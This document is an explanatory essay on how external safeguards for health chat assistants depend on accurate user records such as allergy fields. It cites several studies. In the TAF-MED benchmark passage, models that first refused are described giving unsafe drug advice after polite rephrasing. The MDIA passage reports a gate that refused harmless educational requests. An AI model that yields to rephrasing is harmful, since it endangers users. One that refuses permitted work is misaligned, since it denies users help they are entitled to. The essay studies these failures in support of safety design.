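# How external AI safeguards depend on the user information recorded for them

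## What an external safeguard checks, and where its information comes from

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce replies. People ask these assistants about medicines, symptoms and personal crises, where a wrong answer can hurt someone. Companies therefore often add an external safeguard, which is a check that runs outside the model and can block a reply or action, change it, or pass the case to a human. Some safeguards examine only the wording of the reply. Others compare the reply with facts about the user, such as an allergy or a pregnancy, which the system keeps in a structured list called the state record. A safeguard that relies on a state record can apply every rule correctly and still let a dangerous reply through if the record is wrong or lacks the relevant fact.

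Suppose a user mentions, during a conversation about a trip abroad, that amoxicillin once made their throat close. Amoxicillin is a penicillin antibiotic, and a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Weeks later, the same user has a tooth infection and asks which antibiotics treat it. Amoxicillin is a standard answer. The company behind the assistant has written a rule that blocks any reply suggesting a penicillin if the state record lists a penicillin allergy. The rule is sound, but it protects this user only if their earlier remark was recorded as a penicillin allergy and is still in the record.

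### The path of one fact

The allergy is a safety fact, a fact about the user that changes whether a reply is safe. This fact has to pass through seven steps before it can help protect the user.

| Step | How it can fail in the amoxicillin case | What the safeguard has to work with |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is true of the user | Something else the user ate that day caused the swelling | A filled allergy field, and a needless block |
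| The user states it | The subject never comes up, and nobody asks | An empty field |
| The extractor (the person or model that turns conversation into entries) picks it up | The extractor treats the remark as travel talk and drops it | An empty field |
| The entry has a form the rule can use | The remark lands in a free-text note, where the rule never looks | An empty field |
| The entry is still current | "No known drug allergies" dates from before the reaction, and nobody has replaced it | A stale entry: once true, now false |
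| The rule reads it | The reply gives a brand name that the rule does not match to penicillin | A correct entry, and no match |
| The safeguard acts on it | The rule fires, but only writes a line to a log | A correct entry, a match, and a reply that goes out anyway |

The most common result in the right-hand column is an empty allergy field. The record of a user with no allergies can look the same, and then the safeguard can't distinguish that user from one whose allergy is missing from the record. Its logs will show that the rule ran, found no match and passed the reply, so an engineer looking for a fault won't find one. Each step the information passes through also adds another chance of losing it.

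Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, tested a situation very close to this case, in which a user mentions on Monday that penicillin gives them a rash and asks on Friday what to take for a sinus infection. They wrote 100 conversations of thirty rounds, each with two such facts mentioned in passing, and ran them on models small enough to work on a user's own device. Such devices have little memory, so the software compresses the conversation and discards most of it. The assistant recalled the fact 97% of the time with the full memory, but only 0–1% of the time when the memory was cut to a fifth. The software had to select what to keep before the user asked Friday's question, and nothing marked the passing remark as worth keeping.

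The way those assistants failed is somewhat reassuring, because in 99% of the failures they asked the user to supply the fact again and did not invent a drug. A rule that reads an empty field won't ask for the missing fact unless somebody designs it to. Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety facts belong in a separate store that people can audit, which is roughly a state record. Their figures apply to compressed memory on small models, and a large hosted assistant that rereads the whole transcript has different problems.

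One of those problems is that a stored fact may never be retrieved. Many assistants keep notes about the user and fetch the ones that resemble the current question. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the note and the request have no words in common, so the search misses the note. Six memory systems could recall such facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly, but on 125 questions where the link was implicit, none applied the fact more than 14.4% of the time. The underlying model applied it 84.0% of the time when the researchers gave it the fact directly.

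The test excluded any question that resembled its fact, so the 14.4% score applies to hard cases. The tooth infection is an easier case because "antibiotics" and "amoxicillin" are close in meaning. Keeping a plain profile in view at all times raised the score to 68.8%, which is a good argument for a state record that the rules consult every time, provided the fact reaches the record. *MedMemoryBench* (2026) provides similar evidence from a smaller medical test, in which a memory system named Letta answered 60 of 87 safety-critical questions correctly across five patient samples.

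### Why the check sits outside the model

The model's conversation history may well include the remark about the throat, and the model has certainly learned what amoxicillin is, so it is fair to ask why anyone should build a second mechanism.

In early tests, models often did not use what users had told them only a few messages earlier. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models of the time in short conversations. The user opened with a fact such as a severe allergy, asked some trivia questions, and then asked for a recommendation that the fact made dangerous. Each of five scenarios had 337 cases. When the user mentioned nobody else, the models took proper account of the fact in 75.1% of cases on average. When the user added that three other people were keen on the dangerous activity, the average dropped to 43.2%.

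Those models are now old, and one result in the same study weakens the case for an outside check. Adding one instruction to consider the user's personal risks and constraints raised the pass rate in one scenario from about 48% to 94.6%. Telling the model to be "helpful and harmless" barely changed it. A designer could reasonably conclude that a better prompt was enough.

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 physician-reviewed scenarios, each with three fixed user messages. In the first message, someone with a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, says they will treat themselves and asks what to take. The next two messages ask for the same thing less directly, for example by asking what doctors normally use or what another patient might get. Of the 4,000 resulting conversations, 71.6% contained at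 least one unsafe reply, meaning one that recommended or confirmed a drug, gave a dose, offered a substitute or helped the user obtain the medicine. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe. That rate was 24.4% for Grok 4.3 and 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Another model labelled the replies, and two physicians who checked 400 of the conversations found slightly more unsafe replies than that model had. The definition of unsafe is strict, though. A reply that names the usual antibiotic counts as unsafe even if it also warns the user to go to hospital. The tests also left out the instructions that a real health product would add, so the 71.6% figure doesn't measure how often deployed assistants endanger people. The worrying result is that a model may refuse at first, then answer when the user rephrases politely. Unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first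 message to 63.0% at the second.

Models also have trouble with rules that apply only to some patients. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 models on fixed cases and on cases where a changed detail, such as the patient's age or kidney function, switched a safety rule on or off. Mean accuracy was 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones. The models' explanations often mentioned the new detail, but their final answers kept the old judgement. A few lines of code that read a field don't have this weakness, because the field's value determines the verdict.

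In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) argue that training and prompts can influence a model's behaviour but can't guarantee it. Robot engineers had the same problem with learned controllers, so they added a separate layer that checks each proposed movement and overrides dangerous ones before the robot carries them out. A company can also adjust the constraints in an external layer without retraining the model. Ramnauth and colleagues don't promise absolute guarantees for their own system, partly because it has to estimate its current state. The amoxicillin rule relies on the allergy field for that estimate.

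### Checks that need facts about the user, and checks that don't

In the TAF-MED conversations, the user stated the plan in the first message, so the unsafe replies were not caused by a faulty record. A safeguard that blocked every reply containing a drug name or a dose would have stopped a large share of them without any information about the user.

Many safeguards check only the text of a message. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, sorts messages into categories such as self-harm and hate speech, and it gives the same text the same verdict regardless of who is reading. A ban on stating any dose is a check of this type. It can fail, for example when the model words a dose in a way the filter doesn't catch, but an empty allergy field cannot make it fail. However, the ban applies to everyone, so to protect one user who is allergic to amoxicillin, the company has to keep the model from stating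 an amoxicillin dose to any user.

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the distinction between content-only and personalised checks. A content-only check is a function *f*(*Q*) that returns "safe" or "unsafe", where *Q* is the prescription's diagnosis, drug and dose. A personalised check is a function *f*(*P*, *Q*), where *P* is a patient profile with 20 fields, including allergies, pregnancy, organ function and current medicines. For example, 400 mg of ibuprofen is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin. If *Q* is the same for both patients, a content-only check must give them the same answer. On the paper's benchmark of 5,001 synthetic cases, models trained with the profile were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than matching models trained without it. The models without a profile could catch as many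 dangerous prescriptions only by also blocking many safe ones.

In the benchmark, *P* is always accurate and complete. A deployed safeguard never has *P*, only the state record *R*, so it computes *f*(*R*, *Q*). If *R* lacks the allergy, the function returns "safe", which would be correct only for someone without the allergy. Improving *f* does not help, because the missing information is not in its input. Khosravi and colleagues say that real health records are noisy and incomplete and would need an extraction step first, so the 2% to 4% of unsafe prescriptions that their best models miss is a best case.

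Personalised checks can be simple. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system with a gate that uses a short table of dangerous pairs: anti-inflammatory painkillers with gastrointestinal bleeding, ACE inhibitors (a blood-pressure medicine) with pregnancy, and loperamide (a diarrhoea drug) with fever. When a pair matches, the gate refuses the task or inserts a warning. The drug is easy to find in the text, but information about the condition has to come from the patient.

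Designers can also check entries before they go into the record. The prototype in *TwinGuard-Lite* (2026) admits a new entry only if it comes from an authoritative source, does not conflict with a medicine already on file, and belongs to the right patient. These checks keep out bad entries, but they cannot help when a fact is never submitted. A system that applied the same source test to allergies might even reject the user's own remark about their throat, leaving the field blank.

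A check depends on the user record if its input comes from there, whatever the topic. When a user writes about suicide tonight, the safety information is in the message being screened. But if a user mentioned an overdose last month and asks tonight how many painkillers come in a packet, the check needs the record to take the overdose into account.

### Hospitals have built this before

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's conditions, medicines, allergies and notes. Clinical decision support is software that reads the EHR and warns the clinician, for instance when a doctor orders a drug the patient is allergic to. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), dates the first of these systems to more than 40 years earlier. The HITECH Act, a 2009 federal law, gave health care organisations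 incentives to adopt these systems, and by 2017 more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics had an EHR with some form of decision support.

*Access Medicine*, a report on decision-support studies, points out that checking an order against a list of allergies is conceptually simple, yet catches a kind of human error that "no amount of personal vigilance will entirely eliminate". The reviews that AHRQ cites found that decision support inside electronic ordering systems reliably prevents prescribing errors. It may not lower the total rate of harm from medicines, because errors also happen at stages the software does not cover. AHRQ also says that software that warns against a drug to which the patient has a "documented allergy" is relatively straightforward to write. Most of the difficulty is in getting the allergy documented, because the software cannot warn about an allergy that is missing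 from the record.

The comparison between clinics and AI assistants is weak in places. In a clinic, a trained person routinely asks about allergies and has professional and legal duties to record the answer. The record lasts for years, and each nurse, pharmacist or doctor who opens it has a chance to notice a mistake. When a warning appears, a clinician reads it and decides what to do. An assistant's user mentions things in passing, software often records them, and quite possibly nobody ever looks at the result. These differences suggest that hospital figures will overstate how well an assistant would do. But a text assistant has the advantage of starting from an exact transcript of what the user typed, while a doctor often writes the note from memory. Researchers have measured how much information is lost in both settings.

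### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a general theory of accidents that fits this case closely. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, human or automatic, chooses its actions using a process model, its internal picture of the thing it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. When the model is wrong, the controller can follow its instructions exactly and still cause an accident. The model may be wrong from the start, or it may become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or delayed.

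Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots forming inside. The operators thought it was starting too slowly, so they added heat. An automatic system closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and the trapped gas raised the pressure until the reactor burst. The protection devices all worked as designed. Earlier tests had led everyone involved to believe that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

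For an external safeguard, the process model is the state record, and the feedback is whatever carries facts from the user into that record. Feedback is missing when nobody asks about an allergy, or when the user says something that never reaches the record (an omission). Leaving "No known drug allergies" in place after the reaction is the same sort of mistake as the old catalyst tests. A company can use the theory to decide where to look for failures, but the theory gives no rates, so it can't be used to work out whether a safeguard misses one allergy in a hundred or one in three. Testing the rules against a complete and correct profile, as MedGuardBench does, covers the controller but leaves out the feedback.

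## Choosing the facts to record and the form they take

A state record is only useful if it holds the facts that the safeguard's rules use, so the rules should determine its fields. A designer can write down each rule, list the facts about the user that it needs, and identify where each fact could come from. The last step is easy to skip, but a rule that needs a fact with no source will block everybody or nobody, depending on how the designer handles missing facts.

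### From rules to fields

The table in *MDIA* lists eight dangerous pairs of a treatment and a patient state. The system checks these pairs against whatever the current task mentions about the patient. To apply them to a user who comes back next month, a company would need a record of the facts in the middle column below.

| Treatment to block | Fact the rule needs | Where the fact can come from |
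|---|---|---|
| Loperamide (for diarrhoea) | Fever | The user, on the day |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | Gastrointestinal bleeding | The user, or a medical record |
| ACE inhibitors (for blood pressure) | Pregnancy | The user, who may not know yet |
| Isotretinoin (for acne) | Pregnancy | The user, who may not know yet |
| Succinylcholine (a muscle relaxant used in anaesthesia) | High blood potassium | A laboratory test |
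| MMR vaccine | A weakened immune system | A diagnosis, or the list of medicines |
| Beta-blockers (heart medicines) | Asthma that is out of control | A diagnosis, plus the user's present symptoms |
| Oil in the ear | The patient is an infant | Whoever is typing, probably a parent |

The eight rules need only seven facts, because two of the rules depend on pregnancy. People can't report their own potassium level without a test, so if an assistant has no access to laboratory results, its designers should delete the succinylcholine rule rather than let it run on an empty field. The asthma rule needs two fields, one for the diagnosis, which lasts for years, and one for a flare-up, which may last days. A user who takes methotrexate may never use the word "immunosuppressed", so the software has to infer it from a list of medicines, which must also be in the record. In the ear-oil case, a parent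 is asking about an infant. Every entry has to state whom it describes, because if the software files "infant" under the parent's own profile, it will give wrong verdicts the next time the parent asks about themselves.

Some of MDIA's other rules don't need a field. One rejects yearly dosing of cabotegravir, which is wrong for everyone because patients receive this HIV drug every month or two. The eight pairs also don't include allergies, so a record derived from them alone would have no field for the amoxicillin reaction.

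A rule may need facts that aren't about the user, like the type of task. MDIA's gate runs only when the task is to produce something prescriptive, such as a discharge handout. When the developers let it run on every task, the system refused educational requests that merely mentioned a drug, and its benchmark score fell by 13.8 percentage points. That trial had only 50 cases, and the developers warn against trusting runs of that size. Another change appeared to raise the score by 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered it by 2.5 on all 525. The developers, who work for the company that runs the system, put the benefit of restricting the gate at 2.2 points on the full set.

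Software can do part of this listing. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate a written policy of 88 rules for a medical-records AI agent into a formal language called Cedar. A separate program enforces the translated rules. They come with a schema, which declares every field that a rule may read and the type of value it holds. The program checks each rule against the schema when loading it, so a rule that refers to a misspelt or undeclared field causes an error at once. Without this check, the rule could go live and never find any data.

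The schema can't show whether anything will fill a field. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through their rules. In one set of 300 ordinary tasks, 89 runs tried to write to a patient's record, and the rules blocked all 89. The two rules that fired most often across the whole test, 416 times each, check the same field, which becomes true only after the agent restates the patient's identity and the user confirms it. The recorded runs evidently contained very few such exchanges. The test measured how much of the policy the rules covered and did not establish whether an agent could still do its job under them, but the result is what one would expect when nothing supplies the fact a rule needs.

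### A good entry and a bad one

An assistant should record an allergy for the user whose throat closed after amoxicillin. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* (Obeidat, Ud Din and colleagues, 2026) lists five details that clinicians should record under international guidance. The drug's name lets a prescriber check for that drug and related ones. A description of the reaction distinguishes an allergy from a side effect. Severity shows how urgently to avoid the drug, the date of the reaction helps a clinician judge whether it is still relevant, and the treatment the patient received is another sign of how serious it was. The assistant should also record the date of the entry and its source, because a remark in a chat is weaker evidence than an allergy test.

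| Field | Bad entry | Good entry |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | "Antibiotic allergy" | Amoxicillin, with a code that places it among the penicillins |
| Reaction | Blank | Throat closed |
| Severity | Blank | Severe |
| Date of reaction | Blank | Not asked |
| Treatment received | Blank | Not asked |
| Source and date of entry | Blank | The user, in a chat about travel, with the date of the chat |
| Original wording | Blank | The user's sentence in full |

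The entry "antibiotic allergy" is nearly useless, though it looks cautious. A rule that searches it for penicillins finds no match and lets amoxicillin through. If the designer makes "antibiotic" match every antibiotic, the safeguard blocks all answers about treating the tooth infection, even those that would be safe for this user. Obeidat and colleagues describe the same two harms in hospitals, where a vague entry leads either to a second exposure or to needless avoidance of the best drug.

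The good entry is also incomplete, but it shows where the gaps are, so someone can fill them later. The user never said "severe". The extractor inferred it from the mention of a closing throat, and a reviewer can check that inference against the original sentence.

### Coded terms and free text

A coded term comes from a fixed vocabulary in which amoxicillin has one identifier, however the user spells it. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, reviewed 69 articles on software that compares prescriptions with allergy lists. They advise against free text because such software has trouble using it, but they found no generally accepted vocabulary to replace it. In one comparison they cite, RxNorm, a list of drug names, covered more allergy-causing drugs than the other vocabularies, but only SNOMED CT, a broad clinical vocabulary,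 could encode that a patient's allergy status was unknown.

The search ended in February 2016. Language models now read free text far better than the software of that time, so the case against free text is weaker than it was. But if a model has to interpret a note during the check, the result again depends on a model's judgement, which the company was trying to avoid by moving the check outside.

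Codes cause errors of their own. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) concerns staff who record a penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis and Wilson's disease. In some systems the search covers only the names of individual drugs. Penicillin is a group, so a nurse who types "penicill" sees only penicillamine. Other systems show an alphabetical list with penicillamine above penicillin. Incident databases for 2021 to 2023 held 315 relevant reports. One nursing home patient with a known penicillin allergy died after receiving penicillin for an infection. The GP record listed the allergy as penicillamine. The other reports recorded low or no harm, which NHS England credits to staff who noticed the mistake in time.

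An assistant may have no such staff, and a wrong code is harder to spot than a blank because the field contains a valid value. An extractor that picks the nearest match from a list could make the same mistake. Keeping the user's original wording makes the error easier to catch. If the user's sentence contains "penicillin" and the code means penicillamine, a simple comparison will reveal the conflict.

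### Why the reaction matters as much as the drug

NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, warned in its 2014 guideline on drug allergy that computer systems in primary care often can't distinguish an intolerance from an allergy. A patient who once felt sick after a tablet can be labelled allergic for decades. According to NHS England, about 6% of people have a penicillin allergy label on their records, and up to 90–95% of those labels may be wrong. Patients with the label receive alternative antibiotics, which treat serious infections less effectively and lead to longer hospital stays.

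Vague labels also lead clinicians to disregard warnings. In one study that Légat and colleagues cite, clinicians overrode 81% of 158,023 drug-allergy alerts. One common reason was that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. A record can include that fact, and the more elaborate systems in the review check previously tolerated doses and allergy test results before they warn. A clinician who overrides an alert supplies context that the record lacks. With a chat assistant, there may be nobody who can do that, in which case a missing detail about the reaction leads to a refusal that the user can't override.

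### "None", "not asked" and "unknown"

A blank allergy field could mean that the patient has no allergies or that an allergy wasn't recorded, so Légat and colleagues recommend an explicit entry for "none". Under NICE's *Quality statement 4*, clinicians are asked to choose between "drug allergy", "none known" and "unable to ascertain". The last option covers cases where a doctor isn't sure whether a reaction was an allergy. None of the three clearly describes a patient nobody has asked about allergies.

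HL7, an organisation that publishes standards for exchanging health data, has more specific codes for a missing value. Under "unknown" it lists four cases: nobody asked, the person was asked and didn't know, the person declined to answer, and the answer may become available later. An assistant can use these differences to decide whether to ask the user, however the safeguard treats an unknown value in the meantime. Asking makes sense if nobody has asked yet, but repeating the question is irritating if the person has just declined to answer.

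An entry of "none" should be as complete as any other. HL7's example entry for a patient with no known allergy has a code, a short text, a verification status, a date and the person who made it. The date matters because the user could have a first allergic reaction the following week.

Designers who import data from another system should find out how that system represents missing data. Oracle, which sells hospital record software, documents codes for "no known allergies" and "no known medication allergies", but its interface returns an empty result for "not asked". A program that reads an empty result as "no allergies" will treat every patient who was never asked as having none. The import step can prevent this by writing "not asked" into the state record whenever the result is empty.

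### The same patients in two records

*Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation Between Primary Care and Hospital* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compared two records of the same 223 patients at La Paz University Hospital in Madrid. The hospital and the primary care clinics use separate systems, and neither updates the other. Both have a structured section for allergies. In the hospital, an entry there triggers a warning when a doctor prescribes the drug, which the doctor has to click through to continue. The primary care system gives no warnings, so the doctor has to remember to check the section.

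| | Entry in primary care | No entry in primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in hospital system | 88 | 94 |
| No entry in hospital system | 36 | 5 |

For 12 of the 88 patients with entries in both systems, the two systems listed entirely different drugs. The 5 patients in the last cell did have an allergy on file, but only in free-text notes. The hospital's warning rule had no entry to check for those 5 or for the 36 whose entries were only in primary care. These 41 patients are 18% of the total.

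Bakor and Ramírez summarise the disagreement with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The systems matched on whether an entry existed for 93 of 223 patients, or 41.7%. Given how often each system had an entry, chance alone would produce 53.5%, so kappa is (0.417 − 0.535) / (1 − 0.535) = −0.25. Much of this worse-than-chance result comes from including only patients with an allergy entry, which left out nearly everyone with no entry in either system. Adding 1,000 such patients would have raised kappa to about 0.52 with the same discrepancies. The counts in the table are better evidence, but they may understate how much allergy information is missing from the hospital's records, because the researchers found their patients by searching those records first.

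Most existing entries lacked detail. Severity was unknown for 91.0% of patients in the hospital system and 90.6% in primary care. Only 7.7% of hospital records and 4.0% of primary care records counted as adequate, which required the allergy, a date, the severity and a full description of the symptoms.

One patient with a history of hypersensitivity went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin by accident. Nobody had entered the allergy in the electronic record, so the prescribing system gave no warning. The hospital data contained only four re-exposures, two of which caused a reaction, and that is too few to estimate a rate of harm. The study also counts only allergies written down somewhere, because the researchers didn't interview patients.

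Obeidat and colleagues made a similar comparison of paper records in a general medicine ward in Swabi, Pakistan, where doctors write clinical notes and nurses keep a drug chart called the Kardex. The Kardex gave an allergy status for 94.3% of 88 patients, and the clinical notes for 25.0%. Agreement between the two was close to chance (kappa 0.0079), though such different rates lower kappa by themselves. The Kardex has a space marked for allergies, which probably explains much of the gap.

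A marked space prompts people to write something, but what they write may not be useful. Nine patients had an allergy on record, and none of their entries had all five details. The Kardex entries didn't name a drug and used phrases such as "drug allergy" and "allergic to antibiotics", which are nearly the same as the bad entry in the amoxicillin example. Nine patients is a very small group, but older studies found the same problem. In one general hospital in the review by Légat and colleagues, 114 of 117 allergy boxes were partly complete and the other three were empty.

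The nurses had written "no known drug allergy" or an equivalent in the Kardexes of 78 of the 79 patients with no allergy on record. The auditors saw only the paperwork, so they couldn't tell how often a nurse had asked. A mandatory field in an assistant's record could likewise say "none" for many users without showing whether the assistant had asked them. One way to prevent that is to accept "none" only with a link to the message in which the user said so.

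An assistant can easily end up with several parallel records of a user, such as a chat history, a memory feature, a profile form and an imported health record. The designer has to choose one for the rules to use and make the others update it.

### Rules that test for a check

Some rules check for evidence that somebody reviewed a safety fact, rather than checking the fact itself. The policy that Mondl and colleagues translated requires an allergy review before the agent orders a medicine. Their rule blocks the order unless a field named "user_confirmed_allergy_check" is true. Software sets that field when an earlier message from the user matches a word pattern built from terms such as "allergy", "reviewed", "verified", "none" and "nkda" (no known drug allergies). The rule doesn't compare the drug with the patient's allergies, so once a clinician has confirmed the review, it will allow an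 order for amoxicillin even if the chart lists a penicillin allergy. Depending on how strict the pattern is, answering "none" to some other question might be enough to set the field.

The rule does enforce the policy, and it suits a setting where a clinician has the chart open and can judge its contents. In a consumer assistant, however, the patient would have to confirm, and may not know that amoxicillin is a penicillin.

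Another rule in the set blocks any write to the record of a patient whose data the agent has not retrieved earlier in the session. It replaces a live database query to check whether the patient exists, which could not be made when replaying old runs. The code comments describe the rule as a "soft" substitute.

A stand-in, such as a confirmation that allergies were reviewed, is attractive because it is easier to obtain than an accurate list of allergies. It does little damage if the field's name states what it holds, such as "allergy review confirmed", and the allergies themselves have a separate field. The designer's list of rules and facts should have one row for the review and another for checking the drug against the allergies. An empty row for the check then shows that no rule performs it.

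### Facts that nobody foresaw

A fixed list of fields covers only the dangers that somebody thought of. Suppose a user who takes insulin mentions that they have begun a religious fast. Fasting can make their usual dose dangerous, but if no rule concerns fasting, the record has no place for the remark. A model reading the whole conversation might have made the connection. This is a serious objection to fixed lists, and keeping the schema tidy can make the problem worse. In their schema's comments, Mondl and colleagues advise against declaring a field before a rule uses it, so nobody collects the fact until then.

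The usual reply is to keep free text beside the fields, as HL7's format allows, but that text protects a user only if a person or a model reads it. The five Madrid patients' allergies were in the notes, where they could not trigger a warning. A plain profile kept in the model's view, like the one Li and colleagues tested, is worth having as a second safeguard, though it still failed in almost a third of their hard cases.

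Saved text can also help repair the list. A company that adds a fasting rule next year can search old remarks to fill in the new field for existing users. If it had kept only codes, it would have to ask everyone again. The drawback is that the company stores sensitive remarks that no rule yet needs. A text box also makes it easy to skip the code. Both Madrid systems let staff type a drug's name freely instead of choosing it from a list. It is safer to require the code, attach the text to it, and send any remark the extractor can't code to a person.

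Adding fields won't cover every rule in a written policy. Mondl and colleagues left out the rules that no field could express, such as one that forbids the agent to fill in details the user never gave. To enforce that rule, a person or another model has to compare the agent's order with the conversation and judge whether the agent made something up.

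## Getting the facts from the user

Even a well-designed allergy field stays empty until someone reports the allergy, and with a chat assistant that is usually the user. The user in the amoxicillin example brought up their reaction unprompted, in a conversation about something else. Many people wouldn't. They may not know that it matters, may have forgotten it, or may prefer to keep it private. Others would willingly share it if asked.

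Elicitation means getting a user to state a safety fact, either by asking for it or by giving them a chance to mention it. A good question can help with ignorance and forgetting, but it helps much less when the user has decided not to tell.

### What people keep from their doctors

In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), Levy, Scherer and colleagues asked 4,510 US adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven kinds of information. The share who had was 81.1% in a sample with a mean age of 36 and 61.4% in a second sample of people aged 50 and over.

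Those totals overstate the problem for a safeguard, because people most often withheld their disagreement with the clinician's advice, which no drug rule depends on. Fewer people withheld facts about medicines.

| Kept from a clinician at least once | Younger sample | Aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Not taking a prescribed medicine as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Taking a certain medicine | 15.5% | 10.4% |
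| Taking someone else's prescription medicine | 13.9% | 8.8% |

The survey counted anyone who had ever done this, so it can't show how often people answer a particular question falsely. Both samples came from online panels, and people who hide things from doctors may also hide them in a survey.

People's reasons for withholding information are more useful to a designer than the totals. In the younger sample, people cited fear of a lecture or of being judged in 81.8% of cases, and not wanting to use up the clinician's time in 45.2%. An assistant may have an advantage in both respects, though the survey asked only about human clinicians. In 38.6% of cases people "didn't think it mattered", which an assistant can address by explaining why it is asking. In 34.5% they didn't want the information in their medical record, and storing it in a company's database instead is unlikely to reassure them.

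People are even more reluctant to disclose signs of crisis. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) used the same two surveys to look at depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Of the people who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% of the younger sample and 40.0% of the older had kept at least one from a clinician. For suicidal thoughts alone, the figures were 37.8% and 37.0%. In more than half of cases, one reason people gave was that they did not want it in their record. An empty self-harm field is therefore weak evidence that there is nothing to record, even when somebody has asked.

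### Patients' accounts and their records

*Safety work and risk management as burdens of treatment in primary care* (Daker-White, Hays and colleagues, 2018) compared what 25 older patients in Greater Manchester told interviewers with what their family doctors' records contained. All the patients had several long-term conditions. The two accounts differed for 24 of them. Thirteen patients did not mention drug allergies or sensitivities that were in their records, and four allergies that patients did mention were missing from the records.

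The researchers didn't try to establish which source was right. Many penicillin allergy labels are wrong, so some of the thirteen may have had no real allergy to report. Errors in the records are a less likely explanation for other gaps. One patient appeared not to know about an earlier stroke or mini-stroke, so asking could not have revealed it. Four elderly men did not tell a younger female researcher about erectile dysfunction or their prescriptions for sildenafil (Viagra). Their embarrassment is understandable, but sildenafil can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure in someone who takes nitrates for angina, so a drug rule may depend on the information they withheld.

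A company that can import a health record should still ask the user, since each source holds allergies that the other lacks.

The wording of a question strongly affects what people report. Hayward, Valery and colleagues (2016), in *Prevalence of medication discrepancies in patients with cirrhosis*, interviewed 50 patients with advanced liver scarring at a hospital clinic in Brisbane. When the interviewer asked for a list of medicines, patients volunteered only 31.8% of their over-the-counter, complementary and alternative products. They mentioned the rest when the interviewer asked specifically about such products. Seven patients said they took no medicines at all, and two of them then named some.

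In the same study, 27 patients (54%) had at least one significant discrepancy, one that a panel of clinicians thought could lead to harm within a week. All 27 were taking something missing from their hospital record, and 16 patients also didn't mention a medicine that was listed there. Five patients were using opiates or anti-inflammatory painkillers that nobody had recorded. An assistant that asks "What medicines do you take?" could easily get an honest answer that leaves out ibuprofen.

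### When a computer asks the questions

A program can ask every patient every specific question, which a busy doctor can't. In *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice*, Zakim, Braun and colleagues (2008) tested such a program at a hospital in Stuttgart. It had about 8,000 nodes arranged in decision trees. A patient's earlier answers determined which trees opened, so patients skipped questions that didn't apply to them, but the program asked everyone about medicines and allergies.

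For 45 patients, the computer histories contained 160 problems missing from the physicians' histories, which contained 13 missing from the computer's. The computer found four patients who had reacted to penicillin with hives, and the physicians had recorded two.

The comparison probably overstates the computer's advantage. Patients had already spoken to a doctor, which may have helped them remember more, and some of the 160 problems may have come up in that conversation without being recorded in the chart. The program's designer holds a patent on the technology and also extracted the computer's findings for the comparison. Nobody interviewed the patients again to check. Still, the gap of 160 to 13 is too wide for these weaknesses to explain fully.

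Some patients with diabetes answered "No" when the program asked whether they had it. A logic error in the branching kept the program from asking one patient with a kidney infection the relevant questions. About a quarter of the 98 people who used the program found some questions hard to understand, and most of those named the questions about medication. A structured interview collects more facts than an open one, but it also records false denials, which look the same as true ones.

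### How much the facts improve a reply

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, built a benchmark called PENGUIN to measure how much a model's replies improve when it knows about the user. It has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question, such as whether to leave a partner of five years, with a profile of up to ten attributes:

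- age, gender, marital status, profession, economic situation and education
- health, mental health and any history of self-harm
- current emotion

Six models answered each question with and without the profile. GPT-4o, which saw the profile in both cases, scored the replies from 1 to 5. The mean score was 2.79 without the profile and 4.00 with it.

That is a big improvement, but the "safety" score averages sensitivity to risk, empathy, and how well the reply fits the user's situation. A model that has the profile will almost certainly do better on fit, so the gain doesn't measure how many dangerous replies were prevented. The profile also has no fields for drug allergies or current medicines, so PENGUIN is better evidence about people in distress than about drug rules.

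The three most useful attributes were current emotion, mental health and self-harm, but always supplying those three gave only moderate results. The researchers got the best scores by trying all 120 possible sets of three for each scenario, which a live assistant can't do. They therefore designed RAISE, a method for finding good sequences of questions in advance.

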